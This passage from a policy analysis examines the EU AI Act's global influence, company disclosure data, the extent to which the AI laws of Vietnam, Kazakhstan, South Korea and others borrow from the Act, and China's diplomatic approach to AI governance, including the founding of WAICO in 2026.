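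Engler examined three parts of the proposal in light of how companies build and sell AI, and was more doubtful.

It expected a real Brussels effect for AI inside products that regulators already control, such as cars and medical devices, because factories make these goods in long uniform runs and each variation costs money. But Europe would not write these rules alone, because the Act leaves the details to standards bodies in which foreign companies and governments also take part.

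The forecast for AI that makes decisions about people depended on how connected the system is. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on one worldwide network of users, so Microsoft, its owner, would find it hard to apply European rules only to Europeans, and would lobby against conflicting laws elsewhere. A supplier that builds a separate résumé-screening tool for each client and country could follow the Act in Europe and keep only the cheap parts elsewhere, such as automatic logs, while dropping human oversight and careful data cleaning.

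Engler was most confident that the smallest duty, requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines, would spread worldwide. Websites would do this everywhere because adding a line of text is easy, but smartphone apps might not, because companies often tailor them to each country. Although Engler's forecast was the more sceptical one overall, it was more confident on this point than the optimistic forecast, which gave only a modest chance that companies would extend such labels to other markets.

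The forecasts differ most over hiring and staff-management software, and nobody can settle that disagreement yet because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. A company's failure to follow a rule before it applies does not show how the company would behave afterwards. The forecast about legislation is easier to check, and CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few copycat laws. Both forecasts appeared before ChatGPT, so neither covered frontier models in much depth. The best evidence on those models is still the behaviour of individual developers. For example, OpenAI resumed writing about manipulation after the Code required it.

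### Who cites the AI Act

The widest evidence on companies comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, published in July 2026 and described in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent cited the AI Act, and 47 percent of the companies that cited it had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation saw a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but is "visible, significant" and strongest where companies have most to gain from the European market.

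Each percentage applies to a smaller group than the last. Thirteen percent of 2,973 is about 386 companies, 53 percent of those is about 205, and 47 percent of those is about 96. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act therefore make up about 3 percent of the sample. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true count could be between 91 and 102, which is still about 3 percent.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the dataset's main report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, supports this calculation. It counts 2,972 companies, gives the same 13 and 53 percent, and puts "nearly half" of the companies citing the Act outside the EU. One page gives the share with a framework as 28.7 percent, which must be a mistake. The two highest sector rates are 34.4 percent in communication services and 26.6 percent in information technology, so the average for all sectors can't reach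 28.7 percent. The same page also has nearly nine in ten companies naming no framework, which fits 13 percent.

Companies outside the EU make up 47 percent of those that cite the Act, but at least 77 percent of the sample. The report lists 676 companies in Europe without the UK, including Swiss and Norwegian firms, so at most 676 are from the EU. At least 16 percent of EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4 percent of the others.

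American companies make up 35 percent of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, or about 34 firms, and more than half of those are in information technology. One in five American IT companies in the dataset cites the Act. Asian companies make up roughly 28 percent of the non-EU group, or about 27 of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample. The Act has clearly reached some American technology companies but has barely reached large companies elsewhere outside the EU.

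It is also unclear which kind of Brussels effect these companies show. Greenleaf complains that people use the term loosely and separates four meanings: direct application to foreign companies, copying by foreign legislatures, voluntary extension by companies, and adoption in international agreements and standards. Only voluntary extension is Bradford's original idea. Hajdari's article first says that the non-EU companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that a company based in Seattle can still fall under it. Many of the 96 probably cite the law because it binds their European business, which is direct application. The dataset can't be used to distinguish those companies from any that follow the Act where they don't have to.

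The way the data were collected is a further reason to treat a citation as weak evidence of changed conduct. The Foundation's researchers used a language model to extract explicit statements from companies' annual reports, websites and policies. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This is a reasonable way to measure what companies disclose, but it can't detect companies that cite the Act and do nothing to comply. It also misses companies that comply without saying so, so the 3 percent figure could understate compliance.

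A sentence in a policy document also takes little effort to write, and the duties that matter most to ordinary companies did not yet apply. Hajdari writes that the high-risk rules take effect in August 2026, which was the date before they were postponed. A company could therefore say in July that it aligned with the Act without having done anything the Act required of it.

Other figures in the report suggest that companies say more about AI governance than they do. About 40 percent of companies report that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 2.7 percent, about 80 companies, report a formal registry of the AI models they use. So at least about 125 of the 205 companies that cite the Act disclose no registry. The Act doesn't require a registry under that name, and some companies may keep one privately, but a company can't easily control systems it hasn't listed. In addition, 72 percent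 of the sample reports no impact assessment of any kind.

According to Hajdari, the non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than the EU ones on clear AI plans, board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have caused this difference, but selection explains it at least as well. An American company that discusses a European law in its public documents probably has a large legal department and European customers, and would probably have had a board committee without the Act. Large companies in the sample are nearly twice as likely as small ones to have an AI strategy.

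The sample is weighted towards large companies. The Foundation picked companies by stock market value and number of employees, gave more weight to sectors where AI threatens workers, and added others that investors had nominated. The rate among all the world's companies is therefore probably below 3 percent. The sample is also weak evidence about frontier developers, since more than a fifth of its companies are in materials and utilities.

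Better evidence would come from comparing the same product across markets. If a company gives users in India a safeguard that only EU law requires, and did not offer it before the EU rule applied, the rule very probably changed the company's conduct. A researcher could make this comparison for chatbot disclosures with little more than a list of websites and an internet connection in each country.

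### When a limited rule spreads

Almada and Radu (2024), whose argument Crum also discusses, accept that parts of the Act may become a global standard. They expect that, as a side-effect, this would weaken protection of the fundamental rights that the EU wanted to promote.

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis by itself. It therefore passed the AI Act under its power to regulate the single market and adapted the method it uses for products such as machinery. Under that method, the maker estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, meets technical requirements, and puts the product on sale. This works for a lift that might fall, but less well for discrimination or surveillance, where each incident may be slight and the harm builds up over many of them. Private standards bodies, in which the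 public has little say, fill in much of the detail.

If companies abroad treat compliance with the Act as proof that a system is trustworthy, they may neglect whatever the Act leaves out. Foreign legislators may also copy the Act's limits, although their own constitutions would let them go further. Almada and Radu think companies are more likely to neglect these gaps than legislators are to copy the limits.

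Their main case is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the draft of December 2023 set out principles for every AI system, whatever its risk class. That could have made up for some of the Act's gaps. But in November 2022 the EU had authorised the Commission to negotiate on its behalf, and the draft instructions were to press for a risk-based treaty fully compatible with the Act. On this reading, the EU used its diplomatic weight to bring the treaty, the stronger human rights instrument, closer to the Act.

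The EU has a fair answer on the treaty. Its member states would have had to obey both texts, and a conflict between them would have left companies and courts unsure which to follow. Testing the wider claim, that the Act crowds out rights protection, requires a comparison with what companies would have done without it. The Foundation's data offer no sign that they would have done much, since only 7 percent of companies report human rights assessments of their AI. More, 18 percent, report data protection assessments, and many countries have had binding data protection law for years. Companies seem to protect rights more when the law requires it, which counts against the idea that regulation distracts them from doing so. The Act also goes beyond ordinary product safety in places, since it will require some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights before they start using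 them.

The argument is about rights, but it has some force for frontier models too. Multiplying likelihood by severity requires an estimate of likelihood, and nobody has a good one for a disaster that has never happened. Frontier safety frameworks partly avoid this problem by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Governments that copied the Act's general approach to risk without its special rules for frontier models would miss the part designed for the worst harms.

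### Learning or market power

Crum doubts that "Brussels effect" is the right description and prefers "experimentalist governance", a theory by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, several jurisdictions face the same problem, and none knows the best solution or can impose one. Each tries its own rules, watches how the others' rules work, and copies selectively. Their rules may grow alike over time, or stay different where conditions differ. The EU would learn from others about as much as it influenced them.

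Crum gives three reasons why AI fits this theory better than privacy did. Privacy law could build on familiar rights, while the risks of AI are deeply uncertain. Companies need regulation to make customers trust AI, so they don't simply see it as a burden. And a few giants may not come to dominate the AI market as they did most of the internet. Crum thinks the text of the Act also fits the theory, because it is largely procedural and leaves much open for later. *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that the European approach is neither unavoidable nor a gold standard, though others can learn from it.

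The reason about market structure is the weakest for frontier models. The Code's safety chapter is meant for a small group of companies, so the market is concentrated where the safety stakes are highest. The point about trust may even support Bradford, who expects companies to gain if customers prefer AI that meets high standards. The reason about uncertainty is the strongest of the three, and the Code's many precedents in company practice support it.

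Still, learning and market power can work together. Experience from several places may shape what a rule contains, while access to 450 million consumers explains why a company in California obeys it. Crum presents the two theories as points on a spectrum and judged the Act before most of it applied, so later evidence could support either one. Frequent revisions of the Code in response to foreign experience would favour experimentalism. Bradford's theory would gain support if foreign companies adopted a duty worldwide that no other government had imposed.

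Neither theory explains the postponement very well. Crum reports that the Commission was already considering a pause in 2025, under pressure from the American government and from European companies and politicians. A power that could set the world's rules alone should have had less need to give way, and regulators who learn from one another would want evidence that a rule works badly before delaying it.

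## Whose model have other countries followed in their own AI laws?

If European rules spread through market power or learning, some of them should appear in other countries' laws. South Korea, Japan, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have passed AI laws, Brazil's bill is stuck in its lower house, and Canada's has lapsed. All of these texts except Japan's have something in common with the EU's AI Act, but none reproduces it.

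| Country | Status in late 2026 | In common with the EU Act | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | A class of riskier uses, transparency duties, a compute threshold | Outright bans, compulsory outside audits, large fines |
| Japan | Promotion law of 2025 | Very little | Binding duties on developers |
| Vietnam | In force since 1 March 2026 | Risk tiers, definitions, pre-market checks, labelling | A ban on social scoring, rules for general-purpose models |
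| Kazakhstan | In force since 18 January 2026 | Risk tiers, several bans, risk-management steps, labelling | Limits on police face recognition, pre-market checks, rules for general-purpose models |
| Brazil | Senate passed the bill in 2024; the Chamber of Deputies has not | Risk tiers, bans, duties on providers | Not settled |
| Peru | Laws in force | The language of risk | Duties to assess, test or report on general-purpose AI |
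| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | Risk-based duties | Any general AI law |

### What legislators took and what they left

Vietnam's law is the closest to the EU AI Act. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), passed on 10 December, gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before anyone may use it. An outside body checks systems on a list that the prime minister draws up, and providers may check the rest themselves. The medium tier covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with a machine, which is roughly what the EU Act's transparency duties cover. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing,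 describes much of the law's conceptual framework as "lifted" from the EU.

Most of what Vietnam's National Assembly added is industrial policy. The law sets up a national AI fund, gives start-ups vouchers for computing power, and requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure. General-purpose models appear in it only as something the state should build and pay for, especially for Vietnamese and minority languages. The law also bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, and the EU Act has no equivalent ban.

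Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also has three risk tiers, but they are based on what would happen if a system broke down or stopped. A high-risk system is one whose failure could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, the economy or people's lives. The EU instead considers what a system does to people when it works. Software that reliably rejects women's job applications is therefore high-risk in Europe but might not be in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh test is typical of information security, and GRATA International's *Overview of Kazakhstani draft laws on Artificial Intelligence* noted that an early draft mostly carried over provisions from the country's existing law on information systems. Treating risk tiers in a foreign law as evidence of European influence would miss this difference.

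South Korea borrowed less from the EU's law. According to CEPA, developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry and may seek outside certification. Officials mostly enforce the rules after a system is on the market. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover. Along with these duties, Korean developers get tax breaks and research money. Unlike the other four countries with laws, South Korea also puts duties on the developers of very large models.

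Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* describes Japan's approach as innovation-first, with an emphasis on voluntary cooperation. This may understate the pressure on companies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from places without a frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found no binding Japanese rule on general-purpose AI. But a Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and suppliers who want government contracts have to pass tests before release and again after a major model update.

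Brazil has been close to passing a European-style AI law for longer than any other country. Its bill, PL 2338/2023, divides AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and the Senate approved it in late 2024. In June 2026, the president of the Chamber of Deputies said the text was still being drafted and needed prior talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, the vote was postponed until after the autumn elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Meanwhile, Brazil's courts have regulated their own use of AI through a binding resolution that requires them to audit their systems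 and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to Schwab and colleagues.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed expected no return to a general law, because the government's priority is commercial use. In Peru, CEPA counted two AI laws that follow the European pattern and seventeen bills, but cited analysts who doubt that the state can enforce them. In Schwab and colleagues' mapping, Peru has only outright prohibitions, with no definition of general-purpose AI and no duty to assess it, test it or report incidents.

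### Tracing a clause to its source

Shared wording, shared structure, drafters' statements and timing can show that one law borrowed from another. All four kinds of evidence exist for Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. The table compares the ban with three stages of Article 5 of the EU Act. The European Commission's first version comes from a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the April 2023 version from a document by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and the final text from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

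| | Commission draft, 2021 | Draft, April 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Kazakhstan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is rated | Individuals, for "trustworthiness" | Individuals or groups | Individuals or groups | Individuals or groups |
| Over what time | "a certain period of time" | Same | Same | Same |
| Which traits count | "known or predicted" | "known, inferred or predicted" | Same | "known, assumed or predicted" |
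| Must the score lead to unfair treatment? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exceptions | None | None | None | Wherever another law allows it |

The Kazakh clause mentions groups, omits "trustworthiness", and has a middle term between "known" and "predicted". It therefore comes from a European text of 2023 or later, and probably from the final Act, because the bill reached the Kazakh parliament only in March 2025. The surrounding clauses support this. The Kazakh list opens with manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring, in the same order as the European one. Article 18 of the Kazakh law describes risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's life, and its steps closely follow Article 9 of the EU Act, including the phrase "appropriate and targeted risk management measures".

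People close to the drafting of Kazakhstan's AI bill also acknowledged the EU's influence. Saimova (2025) listed the EU's risk-based approach among the foreign practices that Kazakhstan could integrate, in *Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan*, published by a parliamentary research institute. The lawyers Zhanysbayeva and Ryzhkina wrote in *Draft Law of the Republic of Kazakhstan "On Artificial Intelligence"* that the EU Act had "in part, served as a foundation" for the bill.

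Kazakhstan's version, though, is stricter on companies than the EU's and looser on the state. The EU bans scoring only when it leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context in which the data arose. Kazakhstan dropped this condition, so on its face the ban covers any company that rates people on predicted traits, even harmlessly. But the ban allows any exception created by another statute, and a government with a compliant parliament can create one whenever it wants. Kazakhstan's law also omits the EU's limits on live face recognition by police.

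### Why similar text can mislead

Similar wording is weaker evidence that one law copied another when both could have drawn on a third text. Vietnam's law defines an AI system as one that draws inferences from its input to produce things like "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The EU Act's definition, quoted in Musthafa and Arundhati (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, is almost the same. But *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* points out that the core of that definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Vietnam's drafters could have taken it from there without using the EU Act.

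Small, unnecessary details are better evidence of borrowing. The OECD's text describes AI systems that "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", while the EU's describes a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Vietnam uses the EU's phrase. Vietnam's labelling duty could have come from either the EU or China, since both require visible and machine-readable labels on AI-generated content. But Vietnam's law adds that labels on artistic works must not obstruct the work's "display, performance, or enjoyment". The EU Act has nearly the same exception, and two legislatures are unlikely to have thought of it separately. South Korea's use of a compute threshold doesn't show whose model it followed, because both the EU Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used one.

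The English text of the Kazakh law is an unofficial translation, and a translator who knew the EU Act may have used its phrases. The difference between "inferred" and "assumed" may also come from the translator. But translation can't explain the order of the bans or the missing condition, so comparing the laws' structure matters as much as comparing their wording.

Researchers can automate the search for matching passages. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) labelled 4,721 pairs of legislative passages by how closely they matched, trained models to sort new pairs into five classes, and suggested using the method to study how policies spread between countries. The method finds pairs worth reading, but a similarity score can't show which text came first or whether both drew on a common source, and a high score may reflect only legal style. *Semantic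 Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) compared the EU Act with texts on ethical theories and found it closest to duty-based ethics with all eight language models tested. The researchers warned that any law about rights and obligations might give this result, and recommended comparing the Act with a large body of other legislation before drawing conclusions. Likewise, two AI laws should count as related only if they resemble each other more than either resembles an ordinary consumer protection statute.

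Similar conduct can also be mistaken for European influence. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. One of the 2022 forecasts was that European law would spread this practice, but the expert said that in Chile it followed a recommendation from the national consumer agency.

### Few imitators or many borrowers

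Scholars disagree about how much the EU's AI Act has influenced other countries' laws. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, found that apart from Peru, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. She gave three reasons. Even EU lawyers struggle to follow the Act's combination of product audits, rights assessments and voluntary codes. The EU legislated before international forums had settled on an approach. Companies also face heavy costs before they can sell anything. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* also predicted limited influence, partly because other governments want to develop their own rules. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies still use the GDPR's terminology, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act.

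Musthafa and Arundhati, by contrast, argue that some countries are adopting the EU Act's provisions, and that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has put elements of it into its policy documents. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's First Standalone AI Law* calls the Vietnamese law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". Law firms have a reason to stress the resemblance, since clients who already comply with the EU Act will find it reassuring and may pay for advice about it.

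These accounts disagree partly because they were written at different times. Bologa wrote before Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed laws that borrowed heavily from the EU Act. Among the countries she listed as likely imitators, Canada's bill had already lapsed when she wrote, and Brazil's has yet to become law. Chile's government also proposed a bill close to the EU Act. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to pass in its present form, and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. One added that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

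The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as imitation. The sceptics are right that almost no other law combines the EU Act's tiers, duties and penalties, but they are wrong if copying recognisable parts counts, because the Kazakh clause and the Vietnamese exception for art leave little doubt that this has happened. Schwab and colleagues reached a compatible result for a wider group. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects they mapped (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting), yet only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. They also concede that they based their categories partly on the EU Act, one of the laws they measured. Those categories will tend to make other laws look like incomplete copies of the Act, even where a government was attempting something else.

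### Why governments mix models

Trade ties can encourage countries to copy the EU's AI Act, as Siegmann and Anderljung forecast. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) expects Guatemalan exporters that comply with the Act to lobby for the same rules at home, as in the California effect. The EU's neighbours suggest that trade can also make copying unnecessary. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but Switzerland has rejected a similar statute. Swiss companies that sell to the EU must follow the Act anyway, and an expert reviewer attributed the difference between the two countries to Swiss reliance on this cross-border reach.

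Exporters may also have less reason to lobby over AI than they did over privacy. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that an exporter can keep the same model everywhere and change only its documentation, writing a full version for European customers and a thin one for customers at home.

Industrial policy explains many of the omissions. A government that wants a domestic AI industry has reason to copy inexpensive duties, such as labelling, and leave out those that delay products. Vietnam kept the conformity assessments but offers small companies help with the cost. Its fast drafting suggests that ready-made text was useful too. According to Baker McKenzie, the government produced the draft AI law less than three months after passing a different framework.

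Administrative capacity limits what a state can copy. Checking thousands of high-risk systems takes engineers, accredited laboratories and technical standards, which many governments don't have. Vietnam's law leaves most of the details to later decrees, and Kazakhstan's lets owners classify their own systems. Omissions can also create work for courts. Khamidullina, a lawyer writing about the Kazakh law, points out that it doesn't define the developer, distributor or integrator of an AI system. If a local company builds a service on an OpenAI model and the service causes damage, a court will have trouble deciding who is responsible. The EU Act defines many of these roles and gives each its own duties, and Vietnam copied several of them.

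Governments may also avoid copying a single foreign model so as not to side with one bloc. The evidence for this is indirect, because no legislator in these sources says that the aim was to stay neutral. Saimova compared the European, American, Chinese and British approaches and recommended combining the best practices, and Vietnam's law has a chapter on national AI sovereignty. Prestige may matter as much, since Saimova also noted that Kazakhstan could become the second jurisdiction in the world with a comprehensive AI law.

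### How many of these laws cover frontier models

Of the five countries with AI laws in force (Japan, Kazakhstan, Peru, South Korea and Vietnam), only South Korea has frontier safety requirements, and they differ in detail from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues similarly found that governments in their sample adopted the EU's category of high-risk systems, but none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess risks, but none has passed.

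Timing can't fully explain the gap. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, so countries that worked from it had none to copy. But Vietnam and Kazakhstan legislated more than a year after the final Act, which has a chapter on these models. They more likely left such rules out because they would gain little from them. Neither country hosts a frontier developer, and a foreign one could withhold its model rather than accept special conditions for a small market. If the developer already tests its models to satisfy the EU, people in Vietnam and Kazakhstan get much of the benefit without a law of their own, though they don't benefit from duties that only delay a model's release in Europe.

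A general AI law can still cover frontier developers without being aimed at them. Article 12 of Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents. The law counts anyone who trains a model as a developer, and its definition of an incident covers significant damage to life, cybersecurity or critical information systems, whatever the size of the model. Schwab and colleagues concluded that no provider outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents, but Vietnam was not among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The law sets no reporting deadline and leaves the reporting rules to a government decree, so its effect on frontier developers depends largely on what the decree requires and on whether Vietnamese officials can get a response from a company in California.

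## How does China use domestic rules to shape international ones?

Kazakhstan and Vietnam took large parts of their AI laws from the EU, and in July 2026 both signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. They could do both because China wants their backing for its view of how the world should govern AI, whereas the EU has a statute that legislators elsewhere can copy clause by clause. China offers governments principles, training, equipment and a seat in a new organisation in the hope of winning that backing.

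### What Chinese texts mean by discourse power

*Huayuquan* combines *huayu*, "discourse", with *quan*, which can mean "right" or "power". A country that seeks it may want to be heard, or may want to decide what others discuss and in whose terms. Party documents use the word for China's own standing. In October 2015 the Communist Party's Central Committee set the goal of more "institutional discourse power" in global economic governance, which means more say in the bodies where states write rules. Chinese diplomats at the UN use softer words and apply them to other countries. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) quotes several calls to enhance the "representation and voice" of developing countries.

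Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) report in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that Chinese academics want China to push for common principles on AI ethics and regulation in international organisations, and to cooperate with other states on law enforcement and cross-border risks. Many of these academics think that the West "stigmatises" China. They recommend that China look for partners in the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) and pay close attention to what those countries need.

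Officials also speak of "foreign-related rule of law" (*shewai fazhi*), the part of the legal system that deals with other countries, from countermeasures against sanctions to treaties. President Xi Jinping has told officials to plan it together with domestic law, and in November 2023 he urged them to take an active part in making international rules. This policy is only loosely linked to AI. In March 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, reported on its review of outdated laws. The report, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于法律清理工作情况和有关法律和决定处理意见的报告* (2026), lists "emerging" and "foreign-related" fields side by side among the areas where the committee has strengthened lawmaking. AI is an emerging field, but the list doesn't present AI law as a means of influencing other countries. The 2023 measures on generative AI come closer. They mostly concern companies' duties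 at home, but Article 6 encourages participation in writing international rules for the technology.

Foreign analysts go further than any of these texts. In *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants the world's institutions to reflect its authoritarian norms. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło think that Chinese diplomats are deliberately vague, to limit outside scrutiny and leave the government free to do as it likes at home. These are inferences from conduct. China does control online speech at home, so it is reasonable to expect its diplomats to defend that control abroad. It is harder to show that the vagueness is deliberate, since most countries' diplomats speak vaguely at the UN.

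### Rules written for the home market

Chinese regulators have mostly dealt with one use of AI at a time. In 2021 they issued rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news a person sees, and made companies register algorithms that could sway public opinion. In 2022 they required providers of "deep synthesis", synthetic media such as deepfakes, to label what they generate. The 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services produce. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and join the register. Since September 2025, further rules have required a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's data.

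The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), describes China's approach as "trigger-based". Regulators let a technology grow and step in quickly when a concrete problem appears. They often delay sweeping rules until the problem is widespread and politically hard to ignore.

The general laws behind these rules have also begun to mention AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article that directs the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, monitor risks and strengthen safety supervision. The article puts no specific duty on developers. The amendment also lets authorities pursue anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas previously they could pursue only those who attacked its critical infrastructure.

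The government has been slower to produce a general AI law. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the State Council, China's cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft to the legislature, but postponed it to deal with more pressing economic problems. The 2025 plan included only a promise to "promote the legislative work for AI development". In May 2026 the State Council said it would "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI". The journalist Phoebe Zhang, in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean for future*, calls this the first confirmation that China is drafting a comprehensive law.

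The new wording is broader than that of the earlier plans but less definite, because those plans named a draft and its next step. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists the subjects as data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains, which could become one law or several. The legislature has listed AI for review three years running. Two months before the May plan, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, found no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent and expected lawmakers to keep adding AI provisions to existing statutes. A foreign legislator who wanted to copy China's AI law would therefore have to work from separate measures.

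The generative AI measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones. A Chinese company that serves only customers abroad is exempt. Chinese developers would save little by following the same registration and assessment rules abroad, so companies are unlikely to spread these rules to other countries. The government has relied on diplomacy instead.

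### How the wording left China

A principle in China's domestic AI rules also appears in its diplomacy. Article 3 of the generative AI measures, issued in July 2023, commits the state to give equal weight to development and security. Three months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for all countries. The text that China (2025) submitted to a UN science and technology commission contains the same phrase, *fazhan he anquan bingzhong*. According to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a bloc that includes China, Russia, India and several Central Asian states, later agreed to uphold "a balance between development and security" in international AI regulation.

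This doesn't prove that the regulation was the source. Xi was already pairing the two ideas in 2015, when he called security the guarantee of development and development the purpose of security, so the measures and the Initiative probably both draw on older Party doctrine. Other members of the bloc may also have wanted such a balance anyway. Still, wording from Chinese politics now appears in a text that other heads of state approved, which is a modest form of discourse power. The text does not include the regulation's registration and assessment duties.

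| Text | Whom it binds | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies serving the public in mainland China | Content duties, security assessment, registration |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Nobody | Principles, including sovereignty and human control of AI |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | Nobody | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
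| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Nobody | Thirteen points on infrastructure, data, safety and other cooperation |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | States that join | An organisation, its functions and its procedures |

China sponsored the UN resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. Consensus was easier to reach because the text promises training and access and imposes no legal duties. Two months later the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai for representatives of nearly 40 countries. China also set up a Group of Friends for AI capacity-building, which it chairs with Zambia. Basu counts eighty countries and UN bodies in the group.

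The Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, was meant to turn principles into projects. Xinhua's translation, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential "international public good" and treats the UN as the main channel for governing it. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, the Chinese scholar Xiao (2026) writes that the Initiative supplies the norms, the Action Plan supplies the practical cooperation, and neither should be used to contain a rival's technology. Xiao adds that for many developing countries, using AI in health care or farming is more pressing than debating frontier models.

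Chinese diplomats at the UN link AI with development more often than with security. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło collected 794 of the diplomats' UN speeches from 2024 and 2025, marked the themes in each passage, and counted how often each theme occurred together with AI. Development accounted for 165 of the 412 pairings (40 percent), governance for 121, security for 54 (about 13 percent) and criticism of the West for 7. The study also found little about data governance, surveillance or enforcement. The counts are good evidence of what diplomats emphasise at the UN, but the emphasis might differ in other forums, and the counts can't show why diplomats leave a subject out.

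### What the new organisation asks of its members

Twenty-nine countries signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries among the founders, but not the United States or any EU member.

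Eight more governments signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the organisation had 38 founding members by November, and China was the first to approve the agreement. Russia's government accepted it later that month. Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) has the text of the decision.

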